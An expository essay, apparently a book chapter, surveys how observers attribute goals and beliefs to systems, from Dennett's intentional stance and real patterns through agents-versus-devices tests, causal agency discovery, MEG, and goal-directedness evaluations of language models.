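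A second observer could avoid that odd conclusion by saying that she thinks the bell probably rang, and that being heard again is worth nothing once her host has heard her. McGregor and colleagues prove that this alternative is always available, because we can rewrite any environment so that only the first success counts, and the beliefs then update in the ordinary way. The two observers disagree about what the visitor believes, but they predict the same behaviour. The beliefs we attribute to her therefore depend partly on how we describe her goal.

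### Matching beliefs to internal states

An observer who can see inside a system has more evidence to use. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) propose a test that uses a machine's internal states as well as its inputs and outputs. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent has only indirect information about the state of the world.) The interpreter assigns each internal state a belief, which consists of probabilities for the possible states of the world. After each input, the machine's new internal state must correspond to the belief that Bayes's rule would produce. Its output must also be the best action given that belief and the goal.

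In their worked example, the machine's internal state is a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as its probability that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. Suppose the number is 0, which on this interpretation means the machine is certain of state 2. It takes an action that, according to its supposed model of the world, makes the two states equally likely. It then receives an input that is three times as likely in state 2 as in state 1. By Bayes's rule, the probability of state 1 should now be 0.25. The machine's update rule moves its number from 0 to 0.25, so the interpretation passes at this step. It would have failed if the number had moved to 0.5.

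The beliefs have to be consistent, but they needn't be correct. A machine could pass the test with a badly mistaken model of its surroundings, as long as it updated that model properly and acted sensibly on it. The test therefore allows for error, which the laws of light and motion do not. But it is very strict about updating, which must be exactly Bayesian, so it would exclude a system that only approximated this. Biehl and Virgo also admit that knowing a system's internal dynamics is a strong assumption.

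The test doesn't rule out trivial interpretations, because any deterministic machine can pass it. We can interpret the machine as having beliefs about a world whose states are a copy of its own internal states. In this interpretation, the machine is always certain which state the world is in, and its goal is to produce whatever output it does produce in that state. Its beliefs then update correctly and every output is optimal.

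The test is more useful when the claim is specific. If someone says that a number in a weather station's memory is the station's estimate of the probability of rain, we can check whether the number rises when the air pressure falls, as such an estimate should. If the number had no immediate effect on what the station did, we couldn't check this from its behaviour alone.

### The opposite goal, pursued perversely

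So far, we have assumed that the system is ideally rational and that only its goals and beliefs are in doubt. Real people make mistakes, so an interpreter can also vary how rational they take the agent to be. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study the problem of inferring goals and rationality together. They split a policy into a reward function, which scores the available actions, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes.

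We have described the robot at the fork as wanting to arrive soon and choosing the path with the highest score. But we could also describe it as wanting to arrive late and always choosing the path that scores lowest by that goal.

| | Wants to arrive soon, picks the highest score | Wants to arrive late, picks the lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Left path, 40 seconds | −40 | 40 |
| Right path, 55 seconds | −55 | 55 |
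| Path taken | Left | Left |

The two descriptions agree for every other pair of estimates, so watching the robot at more forks won't distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the same reversal works for any policy. If we reverse both the reward function and the planner's response to it, the behaviour stays the same. Any reward function is compatible with any policy, given a suitable planner.

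Both descriptions predict the robot's behaviour equally well, but an engineer who wants to give the robot what it wants would clear its path under one description and block it under the other. Armstrong and Mindermann are concerned with AI systems that would learn people's goals by watching them and then act on those goals. Without some assumption about how rational people are, anything such a system does could turn out to be at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

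### Does simplicity help?

The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Wanting to arrive late and perversely arriving early seems a needlessly complicated story. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and by this measure the perverse story is hardly more complicated than the sensible one. It adds two minus signs, which take up very little space in a program. (The measure depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the sensible story is far shorter, but only by building the answer into the language.)

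They also find three degenerate explanations that are nearly as short as any explanation can be. The agent may want nothing and simply follow its policy. It may want only to do what its policy dictates, and act on that desire. It may want to avoid what its policy dictates, but always choose the action it likes least. Each explanation adds only a few lines to a program for the policy.

A realistic account of a person's goals and biases would probably be longer, though Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this but do not prove it. They point out that it would have to quantify each bias. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and a full account would have to explain why this effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine.

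This part of the argument is weaker. A long explanation may still be the shortest one available, since whatever produces human behaviour is bound to be complicated. The same reasoning would also cause trouble in physics, where we could put the entire history of the universe into its "initial conditions" and add a law under which nothing further happens. Few physicists would conclude from this that a preference for simple laws is hopeless. If people's behaviour comes from goals and biases, describing those might be the shortest way to generate it. The degenerate explanations would then be slightly longer, though the version with two minus signs would be almost as short.

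Simplicity, tested by whether the goal shortens the description at all, does better against the stone and the toy. The toy's goal is no shorter than its routine. For the stone, "wants to be on the ground" is short, but "accelerates downwards at 9.8 metres per second squared until something stops it" isn't much longer, and it also lets us predict when the stone will land. By contrast, the rules of chess and the goal of winning take only a page or two to state, and they narrow down a strong chess program's moves in more positions than anyone could list.

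### New situations and limited computers

If a goal merely restates a policy, we can't use it to predict behaviour without already knowing the policy. If we have seen only the toy's first three moves, we can construct an environment in which those moves are uniquely optimal, but we would need to know the fourth move to extend the environment to cover it. By contrast, if we have seen the robot take the shorter path three times and conclude that it wants to arrive soon, we can predict what it will do when its map shows roadworks on the left.

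The triviality theorem's force depends on the observer knowing the whole policy in advance. Real observers never do, so they can distinguish useful goals from useless ones by how well each predicts behaviour in new situations. This test can't distinguish a goal from its opposite, though, because a perverse robot that wants to be late but acts against its own goal will avoid the roadworks, just as a robot that wants to be on time would.

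Limits on computation don't count against the perverse robot, because finding the action with the lowest score takes no longer than finding the one with the highest. Some degenerate explanations do appear to waste computation. For example, an agent that wants to follow its policy might have to run the policy once for every action it considers, to find out which action would please it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a few extra lines of code can avoid this, so counting running time as part of an explanation's complexity doesn't exclude the degenerate explanations either.

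McGregor and colleagues' hope for bounded rationality faces a similar obstacle. They prove that their theorem still holds for any restricted class of policies that includes all deterministic ones. To exclude the toy's silly goal, we would have to limit the beliefs we may attribute to it as well as the policies it can follow. A reasonable limit might be that a system can't have beliefs about distinctions it can't register. The toy ignores its sensors, so it would then have no beliefs about its surroundings.

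### Opening up Alice

Knowing an agent's mechanism sometimes reveals which of two opposite goals it has. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, kings over tens. Only a pair of tens in Bob's hand would beat her, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice could fold, but she calls, so the better hand will win the money.

Alice may have called because she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and has concluded from his confidence that he will. The two goals are opposites for this hand, and both explain the call, but they would require different calculations. If Alice's decision procedure estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are above one half, she wants the money. If it estimates them from Bob's manner and calls when they are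 below one half, she wants to seduce him.

In practice, we could also watch Alice in a game where she knows what Bob is holding. If we look inside her brain, we have to work out what each part represents. Armstrong and Mindermann caution that their method works only if we are confident that the part we call "estimate of winning" really is one. Biehl and Virgo's test could help, since a state that represents a probability should change as probabilities do.

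The robot's goal is harder to determine than Alice's. We can read its selection rule in the code, but "take the smaller number" fits both a robot that wants to arrive soon and one that wants to arrive late and always picks the option that is worst for its goal. Alice's two possible goals went with different beliefs, which left different traces in her decision procedure, whereas the robot's beliefs and procedure are the same under either goal.

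The intentional stance assumes, before we look at any evidence, that the robot is rational. This assumption rules out the perverse description, in which the robot chooses its worst option every time. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative" because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour. They argue that people must share many of them, since we often agree about what others want and when they are being foolish.

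We can assume the robot is rational without difficulty, because its behaviour fits a simple goal perfectly. It is less clear what to assume about a man who keeps buying cigarettes while telling his friends that he wants to stop. He may want to stop and be bad at it, or he may want to smoke and also want his friends to think well of him. We could learn more by watching what he does when he is alone or when cigarettes are hard to get, but we would still have to decide which of his actions to count as mistakes.

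## How can an agent model be tested against a mechanical one?

We can find a goal to fit almost any behaviour, so the fit alone is weak evidence that a system is an agent. The evidence is stronger if the goal fits much better than any simple mechanical rule. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) makes this comparison by calculating how probable a system's behaviour would be if the system were pursuing a goal, and how probable it would be if the system were following a mechanical rule. Bayes's theorem then gives the probability that the system is an agent.

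### Devices and agents

A device, in their sense, is a system we describe directly by a rule from inputs to outputs, such as "if there is a wall in front, turn right". An agent is a system we describe by a goal, assuming that it usually does whatever best achieves that goal. Since these are both descriptions, we can try both on any system.

The observer doesn't know in advance which rule or which goal to try. The test therefore takes a weighted average over many rules, which gives the observed actions a probability *D*, and a weighted average over many goals, which gives them a probability *G*. If the observer starts with even odds, then

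*P*(agent | behaviour) = *G* / (*G* + *D*)

Adding more goals makes it more likely that one of them fits, but each goal then gets less weight. An observer therefore can't make the agent description score better than the mechanical one just by inventing goals until one fits.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent's goal is to reach one of the balloons. A device can react to its last move and to what is in front of it, which may be a wall, an empty cell or one of the four balloons. That makes 24 possible situations, and about 280 trillion rules that assign a move to every situation.

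Neither description has to fit perfectly. An agent takes one of the best moves for its goal, except for some fraction of the time when it takes one of the others. The observer doesn't know this fraction and averages over every value from 0 to 1. If *k* of the *T* moves were among the best, the probability of the whole path, given that goal, is

*A* × 1 / ((*T* + 1) × C(*T*, *k*))

Here C(*T*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* steps out of *T*. The factor *A* allows for ties. For each step, we divide by the number of best moves if the agent took one of them, and by the number of other moves if it didn't.

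For a device, the observer averages over all the ways it might respond to each situation. If a situation came up *n* times, and the device moved in the four directions *n*₁, *n*₂, *n*₃ and *n*₄ times, that situation contributes

3! × *n*₁! *n*₂! *n*₃! *n*₄! / (*n* + 3)!

and *D* is the product of these contributions.

### Two ten-step walks

Suppose the triangle has just moved right and the magenta balloon is straight ahead, more than ten cells away across an empty floor. The triangle then takes ten steps to the right. Each step was the only best move for reaching the balloon, so the formula gives 1/11. Working step by step gives the same figure. The observer starts with a probability of 1/2 that the triangle will take the best move, and raises it after each such move to 2/3, then 3/4, and so on to 10/11 for the tenth step. These ten fractions multiply to 1/11. Because magenta is one of four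 possible goals, *G* is 1/44.

Under the device description, the triangle has faced the same situation ten times and responded the same way each time, so *D* is 3! × 10!/13!, or 1/286. This too can be calculated step by step, as 1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 and so on up to 10/13. The device description does worse because the observer has to learn from the path that the triangle goes right, whereas the goal already implies it. The probability that the triangle is an agent is (1/44) / (1/44 + 1/286), or about 87%.

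Now suppose the balloon is five cells up and five across. The triangle last moved up, and it reaches the balloon by a staircase of right, up, right, up, and so on. Right and up are equally good for the first nine steps, so the ties contribute 1/2⁹, and only one move is best on the last step. The agent description gives 1/512 × 1/11 × 1/4, which is 1/22,528. The device description needs two responses, "after up, go right" and "after right, go up", and the triangle gave each of them five times. *D* is therefore (3! × 5!/8!)², or 1/3,136, and the probability of an agent is about 12%.

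The test favours a device even though the triangle took a shortest route to the balloon. The goal allows 252 shortest routes and gives no reason to expect the regular one, whereas the two-part rule predicts it exactly. In this test, a pattern that the goal doesn't explain therefore counts against agency. If the triangle had taken an irregular shortest route, such as right, right, up, right, up, up, right, up, up, right, *G* would still be 1/22,528, but *D* would fall to 1/176,400, and the probability of an agent would rise to 89%.

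These calculations simplify a little by counting only one of the four goals, though any of the others could add to *G*. A balloon directly behind the walking triangle would add almost nothing, because every step would be a mistake. A second balloon further ahead would double *G*. The result for the first walk also holds only if the triangle stops short of the balloon. If the tenth step lands on it, the triangle faces magenta instead of an empty cell just before that step. This is a new situation for a device, and it raises the probability of an agent to 95%.

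The goals and rules that we admit can matter more than anything the triangle does:

| What the observer admits | Straight walk | Regular staircase |
|---|---|---|
| Four goals; rules that use the last move | 87% | 12% |
| One goal; the same rules | 96% | 36% |
| A hundred goals; the same rules | 21% | 0.6% |
| Four goals; rules that use only the cell in front | 87% | 76% |

In the last row, a device can't remember which way it last moved, so it has no simple way to alternate. The same staircase path then looks like the work of an agent.

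McGregor and colleagues proved that any deterministic behaviour fits some goal. The test avoids this problem because it uses a short list of goals chosen beforehand. But McGregor and colleagues point out that this kind of test starts from well-defined classes of agents and non-agents, and they doubt that we can tell the two apart in principle.

### Circles, detours and changes of mind

Orseau and colleagues ran the test on several paths, with these results (converted here from logarithms to odds):

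| Path | Favoured description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Turning at each wall | Device | Over 100 billion to 1 |
| Towards one balloon, then off to the green one | Agent | About 700 trillion to 1 |
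| 100 random moves | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The detour to the blue balloon shows that an agent can be inefficient. The balloon was hard to reach, and a system with no interest in it probably wouldn't have reached it even in 66 steps.

The path along the walls is less convincing. Avoiding walls was not one of the four goals, so the agent description could never have used it, although Orseau and colleagues note that one might be tempted to say the triangle wants to avoid walls. The rules did include "turn when there is a wall in front". The huge odds show that a rule about walls predicts the path better than a desire for balloons does.

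For the triangle that changed direction, Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals, with a probability of 1/(*t* + 1) at step *t*. If an agent has to keep one goal throughout, the first part of the path looks like a long series of mistakes, and the device description is favoured by about a trillion to one. Allowing switches is reasonable because people change their minds. Switching can't explain everything, since each switch makes the path less probable.

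The test can favour one description even when neither fits. It gave 92% to the device on the random path, but we would have predicted the moves better by giving each direction a probability of 1/4 every time than by using either description. The formula divides all the probability between agents and devices, so a high figure for one may only mean that the other was even worse.

### AlphaGo without its search

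Orseau and colleagues also discuss a much larger system, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. It combined a search through possible continuations with a policy network, a neural network that maps a position directly to probabilities for the next move. The policy network is entirely reactive, but it can play at a high level without the search. A mechanical description of it would consist mostly of a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short. They therefore think there is a strong case for taking the intentional stance towards it. By the same comparison, they favour a mechanical description of a falling stone and place the thermostat on the borderline.

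But "it wants to win at Go" predicts a move only if the observer can work out which moves are good. That takes a great deal of computing, which the short description leaves out. The gridworld test makes the same omission on a small scale, because it computes the best routes to each balloon without counting that computing as part of the agent description.

Orseau and colleagues recognise this problem. If we count computing time against rules but not against goals, almost everything may look like an agent, so they suggest a heavier penalty on goals to compensate. If we count it against neither, a device can contain a general program for pursuing goals, along with the particular goal. The device description is then longer than the agent description by at most the length of that program, however complicated the behaviour. So an observer with unlimited computing power would have little reason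 to prefer the agent description of AlphaGo, but we would have more reason to prefer it because we can't do the computing ourselves.

### Would it act differently if its actions had other effects?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that a test based only on what a system actually does could mistake a rock for an agent if the rock happened to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water very well, but it would have sat there in the same way if the pipe had been wider. They also point out that Orseau and colleagues' approach reveals little in very simple cases. If a system makes a single yes-or-no decision, no goal can describe that decision much more briefly than "yes" does.

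Their alternative is to count a system as an agent if it would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. In their example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and can choose left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it chooses right, and 0.3 if it chooses left.

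Suppose we now put the cheese on the left nine times in ten, or change the ice so that the mouse slides the wrong way three times in four. Either change makes left the better choice, with a 0.7 probability of getting the cheese. A mouse that wants the cheese and has learned about the change over repeated trials will switch to left. We can also test what the mouse wants by making its position irrelevant to whether it gets the cheese. It will then stop adjusting to the ice, which shows that its position mattered to it only as a means to the cheese.

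Under this test, failing to adapt counts against agency. A thermostat fails because it would keep switching the heater as before even if we rewired the heater to cool the room. Kenton and colleagues add that the thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent. They say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The training process adapts when actions have new effects, but the finished policy no longer changes.

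The causal test gives the opposite result for AlphaGo's policy network. If we changed the rules so that the player with less territory won, the network would keep playing for more territory until somebody retrained it. I don't think we have to decide which result is right. Someone predicting a game under the usual rules can safely treat the network as wanting to win, but the causal test matters if someone plans to use the network under different rules.

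Kenton and colleagues prove that their method identifies the right decisions and goals, but only under strong assumptions. The experimenter must be able to make every relevant change, and the system must find out about each change and respond in the best possible way. Real mice and people don't always respond that well. If a real system fails to adapt, it may not have noticed the change, or it may not have been able to work out what to do.

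Whether the delivery robot passes the test depends on which variables we put into the model. When its map shows roadworks on the left, the robot goes right, but it is still following the rule "take the smaller number". If we treat the map as one of the robot's inputs, its policy hasn't changed. If we treat updating the map as a way of informing the robot about the world, its policy for the fork has changed, and it passes the test.

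### How well does a goal predict?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure agency by degree. They start from Dennett's idea that we may attribute a goal to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict it. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is the improvement in prediction over a random guess. For a utility function *U* and a policy *π*, it is

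MEG(*U*, *π*) = max over *m* of E[ Σ ( log *m*(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*) ) ]

The sum runs over the system's decisions. At each one, the system has information *s* and takes action *d* out of *n* possible actions, and E is the average over what happens when it follows *π*. The model *m* describes how an agent with utility function *U* would behave. We use the model that best predicts the system's actions, chosen from a family that ranges from perfect pursuit of the goal, through random behaviour, to perfect avoidance of the goal. For each level of success, the family contains the most random policy that achieves it, so that we assume nothing about the system beyond its goal and competence.

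Suppose a mouse that can see the cheese moves towards it 80% of the time, and that getting the cheese is worth 1 and not getting it is worth −1. For a single decision, the model is the softmax that language models use to pick a token, and at a suitable temperature it also gives 80% to moving towards the cheese. The average natural logarithm of the probability it gives the mouse's moves is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess between two moves scores log(1/2) = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moved towards the cheese would have an MEG of 0.69, the highest possible for a single choice between two moves.

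MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives the same score for pursuing a goal as for avoiding it, so a mouse that always ran away from cheese would score as high as one that always ran towards it. They point out that we could give the mouse that runs away a negative score instead.

Under MEG, a system counts as less of an agent if knowing the goal doesn't help us predict what it does. The score is zero if the system acts at random or if nothing it does can affect the goal. But predictions based on the goal only have to be better than chance, not better than those of a mechanical rule. Suppose the goal in the staircase example is to be at the balloon after ten steps. The best model spreads its predictions evenly over the 252 routes that achieve this, so either staircase scores log(4¹⁰/252), about 8.3 out of a possible 13.9. MEG therefore rates the two staircases as equally goal-directed, even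 though Orseau and colleagues' test would attribute the regular one to a device.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a small grid in which a system has to reach a corner while the wind blows it towards a cliff. When they made the system act at random more often, its score fell towards zero. They then kept its policy optimal but made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to as many as four. The score for the official goal fell, because doing well at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. When they instead searched for the goal that best predicted the system's behaviour, the score stayed high. The system always headed for the nearest goal square, so a narrower goal fitted its behaviour better than the official one.

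If the candidate goals can refer to the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score, as the toy car with its fixed routine would. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider only goals about results, such as where the mouse ends up. They warn that scoring a language model by goals for the text it writes would tell us little, since the text is its action. A low score isn't conclusive, because the system may be pursuing a goal that nobody thought to measure.

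### Does the answer depend on the observer?

In each of these tests, the observer has to make choices before the system's behaviour can count as evidence. Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that this is unavoidable. They take an agent to be a system that has a boundary, originates its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They claim that we can judge each of these features only relative to a "reference frame", a set of prior commitments about what counts as having that feature.

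They illustrate the boundary with an example from the physicist Niels Bohr. When a person holds a stick, we may count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. Whether a system originates its actions depends on which causes we include, as in Kenton and colleagues' test. Whether it has a goal depends on what we accept as a meaningful goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has a goal if we count doing that as one. A fixed policy adapts if we count any change of output as adapting, but not if adapting requires a change in how it responds to the same input.

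For Abel and colleagues, no result counts against a system's agency until someone has chosen a frame. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a proof and a precise definition of a frame to later work.

They are right that the answer is relative, as our two walks show, but they go too far in calling the choice of frame "arbitrary". Speed is also relative to a frame, yet once we have picked one, everybody who measures correctly gets the same speed. In the same way, everybody who allows four goals, along with rules that use the last move, will get 12% for the regular staircase. Physicists can also convert a speed from one frame to another, but we have no similar method for agency. Still, some frames are better than others for a given purpose. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that we might choose between frames by how well they predict or explain, which is roughly Dennett's standard.

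*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about measuring goals from behaviour, and extends it to methods that look inside a system. It argues that neither approach can measure goal-directedness objectively, and recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of several interacting agents.

### Tests on language models

Researchers have begun to adapt measures of this kind for language models. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) builds on the agents-and-devices test. It compares the probability of getting a policy by optimising for a randomly chosen goal with the probability of getting it by choosing a policy at random. The ratio of the two is hard to compute directly, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to estimate it. In small artificial worlds, the policies that the classifier rated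 as more goal-directed stayed put less often and kept more places within reach.

They then trained copies of LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta, on maths problems. Some copies learned from every token of an answer and others from only one or ten. This comparison stands in for the difference between many small rewards and a few distant ones. A classifier could tell these copies apart by their internal activity, even when they had trained on a different set of problems. The result shows that training leaves a recognisable trace, but a model that learned from one token per answer needn't have a goal.

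Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked whether models use the abilities they have. They define goal-directedness as

GD = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*\* − *R*₀)

where *R* is the model's average performance on a task, *R*₀ is the performance of random actions, and *R*\* is what the model could achieve if it made full use of its abilities. In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, and it can measure each block as often as it likes with an unreliable ruler. Suppose random pairs average 15 centimetres, the model's own measuring skill would allow 17.4, and it actually builds towers of 16.2. Its score is 1.2/2.4, or one half. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does its best.

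To find *R*\*, the researchers first tested each ability separately, for example by asking the model only for the height of one block. In the spring of 2025, they ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Newer models have since overtaken all eight. Most fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then built with the figures it had. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

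A low score on this measure is evidence that the model isn't pursuing the goal in the prompt, but not necessarily that it lacks agency. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short or to finish promptly. A model that takes fewer measurements to save time might be pursuing the goal of finishing soon efficiently. To find out, we would need to add that goal to the list, just as we had to add a goal about walls for the triangle at the walls.

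Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, put a language model in a world much like the triangle's. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. It made an optimal move 97% of the time on grids 7 cells wide and 79% on grids 15 cells wide. They then rotated and reflected the grids, or swapped the start and the goal. These changes alter which moves lead to the goal but leave the task equally hard, and they made no statistically significant difference to the model's performance.

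That result rules out some simple devices, such as one that prefers to go right, but not one that moves towards the goal whenever the way is clear. Such a device would work equally well after a rotation. It would be perfect on an open grid but do badly in a maze. The model's accuracy followed the same pattern, falling from 100% with no obstacles to 67% in the most maze-like grids. A planner of limited ability might show this pattern too, so to tell the two apart we would need to fit both descriptions to the same moves, as Orseau and colleagues did. Arghal and colleagues instead looked inside the model for its map of the grid, and report that on average 58% of its mistaken moves were correct according to that map.

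They also placed a key in some of the grids. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal, but it also picked up the key in 17% of its attempts when there was no door. Each of these detours is a mistake that counts against agency if the model is described as having only the goal "reach the goal", but it is evidence for agency if the description adds "collect the key" as a second goal and allows some switching between the two. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, which could support either description.

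*Trilemma: How Agents choose between Honesty, Confidentiality, and Task Completion* (2026) proposes a simpler check for longer and less artificial tasks. It observes that if we infer an AI agent's goal from the first half of a task, we can usually forecast the second half far better than we could without that goal. This tests the goal on behaviour that we didn't use to infer it. But it only compares forecasts made with and without the goal, and a mechanical rule learned from the first half might also forecast the second. To show that the agent model is better, we would have to fit both models to the same first half and compare their forecasts of the second.

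## Does a choice model explain behaviour or only predict it?

A falling barometer predicts a storm but doesn't explain it, since breaking the barometer wouldn't prevent the storm. Similarly, a goal might predict a system's behaviour without explaining it. Keshet takes this view of language models, calling attributions of belief to them "predictive and pragmatic rather than ontological", meaning that they help us anticipate what a model will write without showing that it has any beliefs.

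Dennett argues that the intentional stance works because it tracks real patterns, and that these patterns make a causal difference.

### Bars of black dots

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) starts with patterns much simpler than beliefs. A program prints ten rows of ninety dots, each row alternating ten black dots with ten white ones, so that five black bars appear. The program then adds noise by changing some of the dots at random.

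Suppose we want to send one of these pictures to somebody exactly. We can list all the dots, which takes 900 bits, or we can describe the bars and list the exceptions. If a share *p* of the dots has changed, the best code for the exceptions needs on average about

900 × [−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)] bits

| Dots changed | Bits for the exceptions |
|---|---|
| 1% | 73 |
| 10% | 422 |
| 25% | 730 |
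| 33% | 823 |
| 50% | 900 |

Describing the bars takes a few dozen more bits. At 33% noise the description still saves a little, but at 50% it saves nothing because the bars have disappeared.

Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full listing, whether or not anybody has found that description. A short name for a picture doesn't count as such a description, because a naming system has to cover every possible picture of 900 dots, so most of the names would be about 900 bits long.

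Two people can profit by betting on different patterns in the same data. Suppose Jones predicts each dot from the bars alone and is wrong a third of the time. Brown has also found some order in the noise and is wrong only one time in twenty, but each prediction takes him much longer. Brown may call Jones's pattern an illusion, but Jones can reply that he is getting just as rich by making more bets. Dennett remarks that no one has got rich by betting on the patterns astrologers claim to see, only by selling them.

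The same thing can happen with beliefs. Two interpreters might credit a woman called Ella with different beliefs, predict her equally well overall, and disagree about whether she will order the steak or the lobster. Dennett thinks there may then be no further fact about which beliefs she really has. A realist who thinks beliefs are definite states in the head will find this hard to accept.

### A chess player made of dots

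Dennett's second example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It takes place on a grid of cells that are either on or off, and one rule is the entire physics of the grid. At each step, a cell turns on or stays on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on. If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is, and otherwise it turns off or stays off.

Some arrangements of cells behave like objects. A "glider" is a group of five cells that recovers its shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. No cell ever moves, but we can predict where a glider will be without checking each cell, if nothing gets in its way. Mathematicians have proved that one could build a general-purpose computer out of such objects, which could play chess. The science writer William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would need about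 10 trillion cells. At a millimetre per cell, it would fill a screen 3 kilometres wide.

Conway's rule is enough to predict the chess computer perfectly, but it would have to be applied to trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. Someone who knew how groups of gliders stood for chess moves could look for White's best move instead. The chess player's goal doesn't fill a gap in the physics, which is already complete and deterministic. The pattern is still real by Dennett's criterion, because the chess description is so much shorter.

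That description depends on a scheme for reading gliders as moves, and a complicated enough scheme might let us read almost anything as a chess game. The philosopher Tyler Millhouse proposes a stricter test in a passage reprinted on the website Geometry Matters. Under his test, the more complex the interpretation a pattern requires, the less likely the pattern is to be real.

### The Martian and the share order

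Robert Nozick suggested to Dennett that beings far cleverer than us might not need the intentional stance. In *True Believers*, Dennett imagines Martians who can predict everything on Wall Street from the motions of particles. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they can predict each movement of his fingers on the telephone and each vibration of his vocal cords.

Dennett thinks the Martians would still miss a pattern. The broker could have dialled with his other hand or phrased the order differently, or another broker could have placed it, and the market would have responded in the same way. These events have almost nothing in common physically, but each is an order for 500 shares of General Motors.

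The Martians could repeat their calculation for each of these cases and see that the market always reacts the same way. But they would have a long list of particle motions with the same result, and they could extend it to a new case only by doing another calculation. If they looked for a shorter description of what belonged on the list, they would be looking for the pattern that we already use.

Dennett also imagines a prediction contest between an Earthling and a Martian. Both hear Mrs Gardner say on the telephone that her caller is coming home within the hour with the boss and should pick up some wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after working out what happens at every junction on the route, including one where the driver brakes and avoids a crash. Unlike someone predicting a storm from a barometer alone,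 the Earthling can also say what would happen if conditions changed. If a road were closed, the driver would probably go another way and still bring the wine.

In a footnote to *Real Patterns*, Dennett concludes that finding a predictive pattern of this kind is finding a causal power. His example is a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window. It draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo because more of the passers-by in New York can read it. Changing what the sign means affects the crowd more than changing its lettering does.

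A pattern in behaviour does not by itself show what produces it. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett shows that two different processes can produce nearly the same row of black bars. One prints perfect bars and adds noise, while the other starts with blurred clusters of dots and repeatedly sharpens the contrast. Looking at the bars may not tell us which process made them. Dennett makes a similar distinction about people in *True Believers*. He considers it beyond doubt that their behaviour has the pattern the intentional stance describes. He considers it likely in some form, but unproven, that a matching pattern in their brains produces that behaviour.

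### Kim's exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that mental states have no causal work to do if physical states are enough to produce behaviour. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* presents the difficulty as four claims that each seem plausible but apparently can't all be true:

1. Some events have mental causes. Jennie eats a peach because she wants one.
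2. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. Signals from Jennie's brain make her arm move.
3. Mental causes are distinct from physical causes.
4. No event has more than one sufficient cause at a time, unless two independent causes happen to coincide, as when lightning and a dropped match start the same fire.

Jennie's desire depends on her brain state, so the two aren't independent in the way that lightning and a match are. If the brain state is enough to move her arm, her desire seems to play no further part in causing the movement. The argument applies equally to the delivery robot, whose circuits are enough to turn its wheels whatever we say about its goals.

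We could reject the third claim and say that the goal is identical to the state of the circuits. But the same goal can exist in different circuits, just as humans and sharks can both be hungry with very different brains. A larger worry is that the argument may rule out too many causes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers whether it also applies to geology, biology and economics, in which case rising interest rates would never cause anything.

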